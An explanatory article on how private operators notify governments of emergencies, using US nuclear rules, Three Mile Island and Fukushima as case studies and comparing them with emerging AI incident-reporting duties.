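# How private operators notify governments in an emergency, from nuclear plants to AI developers

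## How a notification channel works

Private companies run many hazardous operations, including nuclear plants, airlines, chemical works, pipelines and, in recent years, the largest artificial intelligence (AI) systems. When something goes wrong at one of these, the government usually learns of it from the company. A notification channel consists of the rules on what the company must report, to whom and how soon, and the telephone lines, forms and duty officers used to report it. American nuclear regulators have run such a channel for decades. For AI developers, the duties are new and unsettled. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared the laws of the European Union, California and New York with several voluntary schemes and found no common definition of an incident.

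Authorities depend on the operator (the company that runs the plant, vehicle, network or AI system) because the operator has the instruments and the people on the spot. A regulator usually can't see a pipeline's gauges or a company's server logs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists narrowing this knowledge gap between government and industry as one of the main benefits of incident reporting. The gap is probably wider for AI than for older hazards, because neighbours can see smoke, but a misbehaving model may leave traces only in its developer's records. Even the developer may have only part of the evidence, since, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, signs of trouble can be scattered among cloud providers, partner companies and the firms that build products on a model.

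The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission says it wants power plants to notify it immediately because it may have to act at once to protect people or give accurate information to a worried public. A message that arrives too late for either purpose can still help investigators.

"Reporting" can refer to several kinds of communication. Notification is the first message telling an authority outside the company that something has happened. Escalation means passing a matter upward, inside the company or the government, to someone with the power to act on it. An incident report is a fuller written account that follows later. Public disclosure tells everyone, including investors and the press. A listed American company that suffers a cyberattack may soon have to make both a notification and a disclosure. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* describes a coming duty to tell the federal cybersecurity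 agency within 72 hours and an existing duty to file with the securities regulator within four days of the company's own determination. The company could meet both deadlines without calling the affected party, such as a customer whose records the attackers took.

### From detection to action

Between the start of trouble and the moment somebody stops it, the news has to get through eight steps.

The process starts when an instrument or a person detects a sign of a possible emergency. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers of automatic monitoring that AI developers use. Fast filters screen what goes into and comes out of a model, slower classifiers re-examine whatever the filters flag, and periodic reviews of the logs look for patterns that both have missed. The later layers catch subtler problems but take longer to do so. The monitors don't catch everything. In an analysis of generative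 AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

Recognition is a separate step, in which someone works out what the sign means. An alarm may mean that a dam is failing or only that a sensor is. *Early Warning Systems*, a guide for dam owners, explains how automatic instruments can alert emergency managers directly, but advises that emergency plans should normally wait until someone has looked at the dam. That is sensible because a false evacuation also does harm, but at a remote dam at night the response is delayed while someone drives to the site. In offices the delay is harder to see. *Security Incident Recognition and Reporting (SIRR)* (2017) collects earlier research suggesting that many security incidents inside organisations go undetected, unreported or delayed. In one organisation, employees had reasons to keep quiet even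 though managers said they were willing to investigate.

Someone must then decide to notify, which often means finding a manager who has the authority to do so. The next step is to send the notification. American nuclear plants have a dedicated line to a permanently staffed operations centre. If that line fails, *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, in the eCFR (the online code of US federal regulations), requires operators to use an ordinary telephone or any other workable method. Receipt is a separate step because a message can arrive by the deadline without anyone reading it, as when a web form reaches an empty office on Friday evening.

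The recipient next has to assess the message, escalate it to a person with stop authority (the recognised power to halt the dangerous activity) and make sure that person's order is carried out. Governments can easily neglect these steps. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) states that having a mechanism for receiving reports does not mean having the capacity to act on them. This is correct, although the Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and so has an interest in directing attention to the government's part in the process.

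### Adding up the delays

The arithmetic is simple. If d₁ to d₈ are the delays at the eight steps, the total delay is

D = d₁ + d₂ + … + d₈

and the channel helps only if D is less than T, the time between the start of the event and the point at which nobody can limit the harm any longer. In many emergencies T is not a single cliff edge, because harm mounts gradually and every hour saved is worth something. The sum still shows where the hours went.

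In 2009, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) asked American dam owners to work out how long their emergency action plans (EAPs) would take in practice, according to its *Time Sensitive EAP Initiative*. FERC's *Method for Assessing Time-Sensitive EAPs* (2020) sets out the procedure. The owner assumes that the dam fails suddenly and without warning, estimates how long the flood wave would take to reach the first home, campground or business downstream, and subtracts the time needed to detect the failure, verify it, notify the local emergency managers and get people out. If the result is negative, the plan is too slow and the owner must propose ways to speed it up, such as remote cameras, pre-written messages or an agreement that lets the owner warn residents directly.

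A legal deadline may govern only a small part of the total time. In an invented example, a private water company's dosing pump sticks at 02:00 and begins adding a dangerous amount of a chemical to the supply. The contaminated water will reach the first taps at 08:00, which leaves 360 minutes (T) to act. The law requires the company to notify the health authority within one hour of declaring an emergency, and only a senior official there may order the supply shut off.

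| Step | What happens | Minutes | Clock time at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A downstream sensor raises an alarm | 90 | 03:30 |
| Recognition | The shift engineer suspects the sensor, then confirms the fault with a hand sample | 90 | 05:00 |
| Decision | The engineer reaches a manager, who declares an emergency | 45 | 05:45 |
| Transmission | The manager completes and sends the notification | 20 | 06:05 |
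| Receipt | A duty officer opens it | 10 | 06:15 |
| Assessment | The officer calls back and checks the figures | 45 | 07:00 |
| Escalation | The officer finds the senior official | 40 | 07:40 |
| Action | The official gives the order and crews close the valves | 50 | 08:30 |

The total is 390 minutes, half an hour too long, even though the company used only 20 of the 60 minutes the law allows for notification. If the legislature cut the deadline to 15 minutes, the valves would close at 08:25. Even instant notification would bring that forward only to 08:10, because notification accounts for about a twentieth of the whole delay. A change in stop authority would have saved far more time. If the shift engineer had had the authority to shut off the supply on confirming the fault, the same crews could have finished by 05:50.

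### Triggers, clocks and recipients

A trigger is the event or threshold that creates the duty to notify. It can rest on measurement or judgement, and the nuclear rule uses both. An operator must notify when it declares one of the emergency classes in its emergency plan, a decision that depends heavily on the judgement of control room staff. It must also notify after certain events regardless of anyone's judgement, such as a shutdown required by the plant's technical specifications or an unplanned activation of the system that shuts down a running reactor. One of these triggers covers any event that "results or should have resulted in" emergency cooling water entering the reactor system, so the operator must notify even if a pump fails to start. Another applies when the operator plans a news release about a safety matter, so that the regulator does not first learn of it from the news.

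Measured triggers are hard to dispute, but they cover only the events their designers foresaw. Operators who rely on judgement can report a novel event, but they can also talk themselves out of reporting an obvious one. AI rules rely on judgement, partly because the field has few agreed quantities to measure. Sidhu and colleagues found no standard severity scale for AI incidents. They also note that the EU's AI Act defines reportable incidents mainly by harm that has already happened. Reports made on that basis may be useful records, but they can hardly give early warning of the harm they describe.

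A reporting deadline depends on when the clock starts as well as how long it runs, and the start often matters more. Nuclear plants have one hour from declaring an emergency, but four or eight hours from the occurrence of lesser events. For stores of spent nuclear fuel, the eCFR's *Reporting requirements for specific events and conditions* gives one hour from declaration and, for some other events, four hours from discovery. In the water company's case, a one-hour clock running from occurrence would expire at 03:00, before the alarm sounded. Such a clock works better in a reactor control room, where the operators can see most of the listed events as they happen. With a one-hour clock running from the alarm, the water company would have to call by 04:30 instead of 06:05, before its engineer was sure. If everything else took as long as before, the valves would close at 06:55.

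American cyber regulators have settled on an intermediate starting point for the reporting clock. A federal council on cyber incident reporting recommended starting it when a company "reasonably believes" that a reportable incident has occurred, according to Skadden's *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes* (2023). The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 uses the same starting point and gives companies 72 hours to report. However, the rule needed to put this duty into effect was still under White House review on 11 November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). Reasonable belief is a fair standard because companies cannot report what they do not know, but it leaves detection and most of recognition outside the time limit, so a slow investigation delays the start of the clock.

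Short deadlines are tolerable if the first notice may be incomplete. The Frontier Model Forum objects to deadlines that assume a company has already found the root cause, because they lead to unreliable reports or are impossible to meet. This is a good argument against requiring a full incident report in the first hours, but a weak one against requiring a short early notice. The nuclear rule treats the two separately. After the first call, the operator must immediately report any worsening, the results of its assessments and "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". The regulator can also ask it to keep the line open throughout. The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) explains that the cyber rule would similarly require supplements as new facts come in. If the water company had sent a two-line provisional notice at the 03:30 alarm, the valves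 would have closed at 06:15, or at 07:00 if the duty officer had needed twice as long to understand it.

Rules differ on whether an operator should notify one body or several. A nuclear operator that declares an emergency tells the state or local agencies first, since they would organise any evacuation, and the NRC immediately afterwards. Making two calls in a fixed order takes little effort. American cyber reporting developed without such an order. *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting* describes deadlines ranging from one hour to 60 days, and agencies that variously ask for web forms, portal entries, secure file transfers or emailed documents, so staff must report the same facts several times during an attack.

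Reporting to a single agency that forwards the news to others leaves the company with less to do, but it adds a step. Under the 2022 Act, as codified in the U.S. Code, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would have up to 24 hours to pass a report to the other agencies concerned. If the company took its full 72 hours and CISA its full 24, both would have complied, but the agency that knows the industry best might not learn of the attack until four days after the company came to believe it had happened.

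### Why operators hold back

Operators sometimes delay notification without intending to hide anything, because the people on duty do not know what they are looking at and would be embarrassed to call the government over a faulty sensor. An authority that discovers an unreported incident often cannot tell whether the company hid it or never noticed it, which makes penalties hard to set.

Companies may also hold back a notification to avoid liability, because it records in writing what they knew and when. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, reports that after an incident companies and their insurers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and suppress forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Its evidence comes from cyber insurance, but it says there is no reason to expect AI to be immune. Companies also fear for their reputation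 and trade secrets. The Frontier Model Forum warns that voluntary exchanges of safety information quickly lose their value once participants expect penalties, lawsuits or some advantage to competitors.

Legislators try to encourage candour by protecting companies that report. The U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government* sets out broad protections under the 2022 cyber law. Reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Governments may not use information obtained solely from a company's report to regulate or punish it, unless they have expressly allowed companies to meet a regulatory duty by filing that report. Nobody can sue a company for reporting, and neither the report nor drafts prepared solely for it can be used as evidence in court. However, plaintiffs suing over the breach itself can still demand the underlying logs and emails, so a company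 that mainly fears such a lawsuit gains rather little. Prosecutors may also use reports to pursue crimes arising from the attack.

Confidentiality can also weaken companies' incentive to improve security. *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (2024), an analysis of European data-protection law, argues that fear of fines and bad press can push companies towards better security. It cites Murciano-Goroff, who reconstructed when some 214,000 companies had updated their web server software. After California passed a breach notification law, companies with headquarters there installed updates one to four weeks earlier than others. A fully confidential channel gives up some of that pressure in exchange for faster and franker calls. For an emergency channel, this is probably worthwhile, provided that public disclosure follows later by a separate route.

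### Too many reports

If the penalties for failing to report are heavy and the triggers are vague, a prudent company will report everything. Each trivial notice takes up the recipient's time and delays assessment of the serious ones. Thirty minor notices ahead of the water company's, at four minutes each, would have added two hours. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) recounts that companies commenting on the American cyber rule predicted its broad definition would flood the agency with low-impact reports. Those companies would have had to write the reports, so their warning may deserve somewhat less weight. But the NRC, a regulator with long experience, acted on the same concern in *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000), which cut back the duty to report events of little or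 no safety significance.

Some researchers cited by Sidhu and colleagues, however, want AI companies to report every incident and near miss, because harms that look negligible individually may be severe in aggregate, and a regulator that sees only disasters will miss the pattern. The Frontier Model Forum would leave near misses to voluntary exchange. Much of this disagreement comes from using one channel both to send urgent alerts and to keep records. A near miss can be worth recording even when it doesn't justify an urgent call. The nuclear rule partly separates these functions by grading its deadlines: one hour for a declared emergency, four or eight for lesser events, and in many cases no call at all when a single component fails and its backup was available.

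## Three Mile Island and the American nuclear notification system

On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. The control room crew misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The plant avoided serious damage because the reactor was running at only 9% power and someone closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, urged the company to warn other plants against the same mistake, but no warning reached their control rooms. Eighteen months after the Davis-Besse incident, a similar valve fault and the same mistake ruined a reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania.

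President Jimmy Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, to investigate. The Kemeny Commission found that some emergency plans had never been coordinated with one another, and that the plans used different systems for classifying accidents and different guidelines for notifying officials.

### The morning of 28 March 1979

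The operator, Metropolitan Edison (Met Ed), was running the plant's second reactor at 97% power. The first of the pumps feeding water to its steam generators stopped 36 seconds after 4:00 a.m., according to the Commission's account, which the local watchdog group TMIA has reposted as *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*. The turbine shut down two seconds later, and the reactor followed within about ten seconds. Rising pressure had meanwhile opened a relief valve, which should have closed almost at once. It stuck open, and cooling water drained through it for more than two hours.

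The crew did not know that the valve was still open. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and they took it to mean that the valve had closed. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and the printer that logged them fell over two hours behind. At 4:11 an alarm indicated that water was collecting in the sump of the reactor building, a sign of a leak. But the crew believed the system held too much water, and they had already cut back the emergency cooling. At 6:22 they closed a backup valve at the suggestion of a supervisor who had arrived for the next shift, but the core was already badly damaged.

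| Clock time | Event | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 4:00 | Pumps stop and the reactor shuts down | Detection |
| 4:11 | Sump alarm indicates a leak | Detection |
| 6:22 | Crew closes the backup valve | Recognition, in part |
| About 6:55 | Met Ed declares a site emergency | Recognition and decision |
| 7:02 | Met Ed calls the state emergency agency | Transmission and receipt |
| Soon after 7:00 | Met Ed calls the NRC's regional office and reaches an answering service | Transmission |
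| 7:24 | Met Ed declares a general emergency, its highest class | Decision |
| 7:45 | NRC regional staff learn of the accident | Receipt |
| 7:50 | The governor learns of it from the state agency | Escalation |
| About 8:00 | NRC headquarters activates its operations centre | Escalation |

The regional office, in King of Prussia outside Philadelphia, had not yet opened for the day. The answering service tried to reach the duty officer at home, but he was on his way to work, so the message waited for about 40 minutes. The President's Commission traced the delay through the answering service's log.

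The detail is embarrassing but was easy to fix. However, regional staff learned of the accident 225 minutes after the first pump failure, and about 175 of those minutes passed before Met Ed declared any emergency. Most of the delay was therefore in recognizing the emergency. The NRC could not have closed the valve, since the people with the authority to act were already in the control room. An earlier call might still have helped by bringing in someone who, like the supervisor who suggested closing the backup valve, had not spent hours settling on the wrong explanation.

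### The reading of 1,200 millirem

On 30 March, information reached Washington fairly quickly but lost an essential detail on the way. Early that morning, a supervisor at the plant moved radioactive gas between tanks to relieve pressure, and some of it escaped. At about 8:00 a.m. a helicopter crew measured 1,200 millirem an hour roughly 130 feet above the plant's vent stack. A millirem is a unit of radiation dose, and an American receives about 300 a year from natural sources.

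At NRC headquarters, an official named Lake Barrett had just estimated the dose rate for people on the ground near the plant if a gas storage tank were venting. His estimate, 1,200 millirem an hour, happened to match the helicopter reading, which a colleague relayed within seconds. Officials took the match as confirmation, but the reading came from directly above the stack, before the gas had dispersed, and did not show the dose rate on the ground. At ground level, that rate would have delivered 1,000 millirem in 50 minutes, enough to consider evacuation under federal guidance.

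The NRC officials decided to recommend evacuation without first establishing where the reading came from. At about 9:15 one of them telephoned the director of the state emergency agency and advised evacuating people up to ten miles downwind. The director alerted Kevin Molloy, the emergency coordinator for the county around Harrisburg. According to the Commission's account in TMIA, Molloy notified every fire department within ten miles and warned on the radio that an evacuation might follow. Charles Gallina, an NRC official at the plant, heard about the advice from an upset Met Ed employee whose wife had heard it. Gallina checked the readings, talked to a reactor inspector who thought conditions were improving, and telephoned the regional office and headquarters to try to "call back that evacuation notice".

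Shortly after 10:00, Governor Richard Thornburgh reached the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, who said no evacuation was necessary but suggested that people within five miles downwind stay indoors for half an hour. Thornburgh later asked everyone within ten miles to stay inside, and early that afternoon he advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. Far more people left than he had advised to leave.

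No reporting deadline would have prevented this. Headquarters had the reading little more than an hour after the helicopter crew took it, and the recommendation quickly reached people who could act on it. The failure was in how the reading was assessed, and a single question to the control room might have corrected it. Gallina could ask that question because he was at the plant. Carter sent a senior NRC official, Harold Denton, to the site the same day, and the White House arranged dedicated telephone connections between the plant, the governor and Washington.

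### Emergency classes and action levels

The NRC rewrote its rules in 1980, replacing the conflicting classifications with four emergency classes that every plant would use. It also required action levels, which are conditions written down in advance that put a plant in a particular class. Many are instrument readings. Others are events such as a fire, an earthquake or the loss of electrical power. The shift manager can also use judgement to declare any of the four classes.

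The industry's standard guidance, which the NRC has endorsed, sets thresholds for releases of radioactive gas based on the dose a person could receive at or beyond the site boundary. The thresholds rise tenfold from one upper emergency class to the next.

| Class | General meaning | Action level for a gas release |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | Safety may be declining, but no release needing an outside response is likely | Twice the plant's normal release limit for 60 minutes |
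| Alert | Safety has declined, or may decline, substantially | 10 millirem |
| Site area emergency | Systems that protect the public have failed or probably will | 100 millirem |
| General emergency | The core is melting or may soon melt, and containment could fail | 1,000 millirem |

Control room staff cannot directly read the dose at the site boundary. The operator therefore calculates in advance what reading on a particular monitor, such as the one in the vent stack, would correspond to each dose, and prints that reading in the plant's table. This addresses much of what went wrong on 30 March, because the crew can compare the stack monitor's reading with the table instead of working out in a hurry what a reading at one place means for people at another.

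Appendix E to Part 50 of the NRC's regulations sets the time limits for today's large plants. An operator must be able to assess the condition and declare an emergency within 15 minutes after indications that the plant has passed an action level become available to the crew. The operator must then be able to notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes of the declaration. The NRC added the first limit in 2011, more than 30 years after the accident.

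The first clock starts when the instruments show the condition, even if the crew has not noticed or doesn't believe the readings, so any time lost through slowness or error counts against the crew's limit. This is a stricter starting point than the "reasonable belief" used in American cyber rules.

### From the first reading to the last call

Suppose that at 02:00 a radiation monitor inside a plant's containment building shows a reading above the alert threshold, and the crew has no reason to think the monitor is faulty.

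| Latest time | What the operator must have done | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 02:15 | Declared an alert | 15 minutes from the indication |
| 02:30 | Notified the state and local authorities | 15 minutes from the declaration |
| 03:15 | Notified the NRC and switched on the data link to it | One hour from the declaration |

The last permitted call to the NRC comes 75 minutes after the reading. It should come much sooner, because the operator must call the NRC immediately after the state and local agencies, and the hour is only an outer limit. If the crew finishes calling those agencies at 02:24, it has no good reason to wait until 03:15 to call the NRC.

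If a second reading passes the level for a site area emergency at 02:40, the operator has until 02:55 to declare the higher class and, if it takes all of that time, until 03:10 to tell the state and local authorities. It must also report the change of class to the NRC immediately. In a general emergency, the operator must also recommend protective measures, such as evacuation or staying indoors. State or local officials decide whether to follow the recommendation, and the sirens and broadcasts around the plant should then be able to alert the public within about 15 minutes.

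The notifications at Three Mile Island in 1979 fell within today's outer limits. Met Ed called the state about seven minutes after declaring its site emergency, and NRC staff had the news about 50 minutes after the declaration. The modern rule adds protection by giving operators 15 minutes to declare an emergency, but this works only if the action levels cover what is happening and the instruments show it. The light that misled the crew would have misled them under the modern rule too, although the sump alarm and falling pressure should have prompted them to check the table of action levels.

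### One-hour, four-hour and eight-hour reports

The NRC's notification rule, section 50.72, also sets graded deadlines for events that are not emergencies. The July 2026 eCFR text sorts them as follows.

| Limit | Clock starts | Events |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | Declaration | Any of the four emergency classes |
| One hour | Occurrence | A permitted departure from the plant's technical specifications |
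| Four hours | Occurrence | A shutdown that the specifications require; emergency cooling water entering the reactor system; an unplanned automatic or manual shutdown of a running reactor; an event that prompts a news release or a call to another agency |
| Eight hours | Occurrence | Serious degradation of the plant or its safety barriers; activation of certain safety systems; a condition that could have disabled a safety function; transport of a contaminated person to hospital; a major loss of communications or of the ability to assess an emergency |

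In an emergency, a crew may depart from the plant's licence conditions if this is necessary to protect the public and no permitted action would be enough. The NRC requires a report within an hour because the reactor is then in a state its licence does not cover.

These calls are a poor substitute for an emergency declaration. If the crew at Three Mile Island had never declared an emergency, today's four-hour limit for reporting the reactor's shutdown would have given them until 8:00, 15 minutes after NRC staff actually heard about the accident. The rule says to report "as soon as practical", but an operator that thinks it has had an ordinary shutdown is unlikely to hurry.

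The full incident report comes much later. eCFR's *Licensee event report system* gives operators 60 days from discovering a listed event to submit it in writing. Plants licensed under Part 53, the NRC's new framework for commercial reactors, have their own notification rule in eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating commercial nuclear plants*.

### Telephone lines, inspectors and exercises

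The NRC set up the Emergency Notification System, a standing line to its operations centre, so that plants would no longer reach an answering service. Duty officers there pass each report to managers, technical staff and the regional office. At an alert or any higher emergency level, the operator must also activate the Emergency Response Data System, which sends instrument readings from the plant's computers to the NRC at least once a minute. The NRC can then see the pressure, temperature and radiation levels without asking a busy crew to read them out, though it still needs someone to explain readings that make no sense.

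Resident inspectors are NRC employees who work full-time at a plant and can walk into the control room to ask where a reading was taken. The NRC had begun stationing them at some sites before the accident, and after it extended the programme to every operating plant. Operators must give them immediate, unfettered access and office space, for which the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) suggests 250 square feet at a site with a single reactor. However, the inspectors do not stand watch around the clock, and they may well be at home if an accident happens at 4:00 a.m.

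Operators also have to rehearse, and every two years each plant holds a full exercise in which the crew works through a simulated accident, classifies it and makes the notification calls. NRC inspectors grade the operator, while the Federal Emergency Management Agency grades the state and local response. The scenarios have to vary over an eight-year cycle, and they include an attack on the plant, a rapidly worsening accident and one with no radioactive release. The variation matters because a crew that always rehearses a slow accident ending in a general emergency learns to expect one.

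### How the system has performed

The NRC has long scored operators on the share of their classifications, notifications and protective recommendations that were both accurate and on time. A score below 90% over two years has brought extra attention from inspectors. The score covers both real emergencies and drills, but drills supply nearly all the data because real emergencies are rare. A high score is therefore good evidence that a crew can use the table and complete the form in 15 minutes, but weaker evidence that it would recognise an unexpected accident.

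Real events have exposed problems that a drill might miss. In February 1983, the automatic shutdown system at the Salem plant in New Jersey failed, and the crew had to shut the reactor down by hand. Investigators found that the system had also failed three days earlier without anyone noticing. The operator could not notify the NRC of a failure it had not recognised, and it had restarted the reactor with a safety system that didn't work.

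The event that causes a nuclear emergency can also disable the communication lines, including backups, that the operator needs to report it. At the Vogtle plant in Georgia, a truck struck a support for a power line at 9:20 a.m. on 20 March 1990 and cut off power to the safety systems of a reactor that was shut down for refuelling. The operator declared a site area emergency at 9:40. The power loss had also disabled the control room's main telephone network for calling the state and counties, and NRC investigators found that some of those notifications were late. In August 1992, Hurricane Andrew cut off all communication between the Turkey Point plant in Florida and the outside world for about four hours.

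The system can also be fast. At Nine Mile Point in New York, a transformer fault at 5:48 a.m. on 13 August 1991 knocked out the control room's alarm panels. The operator declared a site area emergency at 6:00, before it understood the cause. The crew did not need a diagnosis before making the calls because a loss of alarms was on the plant's list of emergency conditions. The declaration took twelve minutes, compared with almost three hours at Three Mile Island. That contrast is encouraging, although a handful of well-investigated events cannot establish how often operators are late.

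### Changes proposed since 2024

The industry has tried for some years to reduce the number of calls. In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, its trade association, asked the NRC to stop requiring immediate notification of any nonemergency event. The commissioners agreed in 2021 to consider a narrower change, but told their staff to stop work on it if it would unacceptably weaken the agency's awareness of events or shift the work of gathering information onto resident inspectors.

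In *Proposed Rule*, Furstenau (2024) presented the staff's answer to the commissioners, which would drop six reporting triggers: emergency cooling water entering the reactor system, events that prompt a news release, activation of certain safety systems, conditions that could have disabled a safety function, transport of contaminated people to hospital, and major losses of communications or assessment capability. Operators could send some of the remaining nonemergency reports through an online portal instead of by telephone. The staff estimated a net benefit of $3.7 million to $4.7 million over the life of the rule, depending on the discount rate. That is about $40,000 to $50,000 for each of the country's 90-odd power reactors.

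Furstenau conceded that headquarters and the public would learn of some events later, but argued that inspections and the written reports would keep the NRC informed enough. One employee formally refused to concur, saying the change would reduce openness and leave resident inspectors to fill the gap, contrary to the commissioners' instructions. Another suggested keeping three of the triggers and giving operators more than eight hours to report.

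The staff have a reasonable case on several of these triggers. If a safety system activates correctly and the plant is stable, the NRC can probably wait for the written report. Loss of communications is different because an operator whose emergency line or control room instruments have failed may be unable to notify anyone of the next event, and the authorities need to know about the failure before that event happens. The second employee wanted to keep this trigger unchanged, or at least to ask the states how removing it would affect their ability to protect the public.

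All six triggers were still in the eCFR's text of July 2026, but the NRC is now revising most of its regulations under Executive Order 14300, which President Donald Trump signed in May 2025. Hale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026) reports that the NRC proposed a package in September 2026 that would, among many other changes, update the reporting of nonemergency events. PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regs Get a Speedy Green Light for Reactor Reviews* gives 9 November as the deadline for public comments. According to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*, the first major reactor rule the NRC completed under the order, in October, dealt with test data from government demonstration reactors, not notification.

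A separate proposal, issued by the NRC (2026) in July, could have more effect on the emergency time limits. It would let every type of reactor use performance-based emergency planning, with planning zones fitted to each plant's design. Operators would demonstrate that their arrangements work instead of following Appendix E's detailed requirements. A small reactor that would take days to release anything dangerous may not need the same 15-minute limit as a large one. For large plants, though, fixed limits are easy for inspectors to check and leave crews no room for argument during an emergency.

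## The Fukushima accident and the Japanese government

Japan also had a 15-minute target for nuclear notifications. After an accident at a fuel factory in 1999, its parliament passed a nuclear emergency law with two main triggers, compared with four emergency classes in the American system. Article 10 requires the head of a plant to notify the government and local authorities of listed events, such as losing all alternating-current power for five minutes while a reactor is running. Article 15 covers more serious events that amount to a nuclear emergency, such as losing every means of pumping water into a reactor. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) told its plant heads to aim to fax an Article 10 notice within 15 minutes of learning of the event.

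On 11 March 2011, TEPCO came close to that target at its Fukushima Daiichi plant. An earthquake struck at 14:46, and a tsunami later knocked out the emergency generators. At 15:42 the site superintendent, Masao Yoshida, judged that an Article 10 event had occurred. The faxed notice is stamped 16:00 in a translation by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but the regulator had evidently heard sooner, since it had told a government advisory body by 15:59. The notice listed five reactors when only three had been running. The mistake did no harm, and TEPCO corrected it six weeks later.

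At 16:36 the plant's staff could not read the water level in reactors 1 and 2 or tell whether any water was going in. Yoshida treated this lack of information as an Article 15 event and sent a notice at 16:45. He withdrew it for reactor 1 when a gauge started working again, then reinstated it at 17:07 after losing the reading again. This was good practice because he notified first and corrected the notice within minutes. The government declared a nuclear emergency at 19:03.

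### From the notice to the declaration

The government appointed an Investigation Committee that May. Its *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies* shows where the delays occurred.

| Clock time | Event | Minutes since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 16:36 | Yoshida judges that an Article 15 event has occurred | – |
| 16:45 | TEPCO notifies the regulator | 9 |
| About 17:35 | The industry minister agrees to a declaration | 50 |
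| About 17:42 | The minister asks the prime minister to approve it | 7 |
| By about 18:30 | The prime minister approves | 48 |
| 19:03 | The government issues the declaration | 33 |

TEPCO took nine of the 147 minutes. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), spent much of the next 50 minutes checking TEPCO's judgement for itself. NISA was part of the industry ministry, so its officials then needed the agreement of the minister, Banri Kaieda, who took the matter to Prime Minister Naoto Kan.

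Kan asked whether the reactors might explode or melt down, how much power each produced and what the law said. The officials could not answer many of these questions and had brought no copies of the legislation. Kan left for a meeting of party leaders at about 18:12, returned soon after 18:17 and gave his approval.

The law required the prime minister to declare an emergency immediately on receiving the minister's report. The Investigation Committee's *Wrap-up and Recommendations* concluded that he should have issued the declaration first and asked for details afterwards. That seems right. Kan's questions were sensible for planning the response, but no likely answer would have removed the need for a declaration, and reactor 1 was without cooling while he asked them.

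The declaration did not itself evacuate anyone. The *Declaration of Nuclear Emergency* (2011) noted that nobody had confirmed any radioactive effects outside the plant. According to the Japanese government's *Response to the nuclear emergency*, the governor of Fukushima ordered people within 2 kilometres to leave at 20:50, and Kan extended this to 3 kilometres at 21:23. Kan's order came more than four and a half hours after the Article 15 notice. He widened the zone to 10 kilometres at 5:44 the next morning and to 20 kilometres that evening, after an explosion at reactor 1.

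### Where the planned route broke

Under the government's manual, the plant was to report through TEPCO's headquarters to NISA's emergency response centre in Tokyo, which would pass the information to a crisis centre in the basement of the prime minister's office. National officials, local officials and TEPCO were also to share information and decide on the response together at a second hub, the off-site centre, about 5 kilometres from the plant.

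The earthquake disabled the off-site centre almost at once. The Investigation Committee found that the building lost mains power, then lost emergency power because the shaking had broken a fuel pump. Its dedicated data lines failed at 16:43, leaving satellite telephones as the main link to Tokyo. The vice-minister who was to take charge set out by car at about 17:00, got stuck in traffic, switched to a helicopter and arrived around midnight. Five of the six nearby towns sent nobody because they were busy with the tsunami and the evacuation. Staff got the building working again after 3:00, but it had no filters against radioactive dust, a gap another ministry had pointed out in 2009. They abandoned the building on 15 March.

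Even a working centre would have lacked the power to give orders. NISA had drafted a document delegating some of the prime minister's authority to the vice-minister, and its officials took it to their meeting with Kan but never asked him to approve it. The local staff repeatedly asked whether the delegation had gone through, got no clear answer and decided to act as if it had.

The data link that automatically sent the plant's temperatures and pressures to the government had failed even earlier, at 14:47, when the earthquake cut the power. Asahi Shimbun's *NISA*, a newspaper article on the regulator's findings, reports that TEPCO had left the backup battery unconnected because the cable was too short and the company did not consider the job urgent. The battery would have kept the data flowing for only about 50 minutes, until the tsunami broke the whole system, so the government would still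 have had no readings when the cooling failed.

The loss of data also severely limited SPEEDI, a computer system for forecasting where radioactive material will drift. Guidelines described how to use SPEEDI without readings from the plant, but many officials believed it was useless for planning evacuations without them. The ministers choosing the evacuation zones had not invited senior officials from the ministry that ran SPEEDI, and nobody present mentioned it.

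NISA therefore depended on spoken reports. TEPCO had posted several employees to NISA's emergency centre, where they telephoned TEPCO headquarters for answers and relayed them. Headquarters had a live video link to the plant, but hardly anyone at the emergency centre knew about it, and NISA did not send anyone to headquarters to watch it. NISA's five remaining inspectors at the plant used a satellite telephone in a vehicle outside, until rising radiation made the vehicle hard to reach. They left at about 5:00 on 12 March, and the plant had no inspectors for more than a day.

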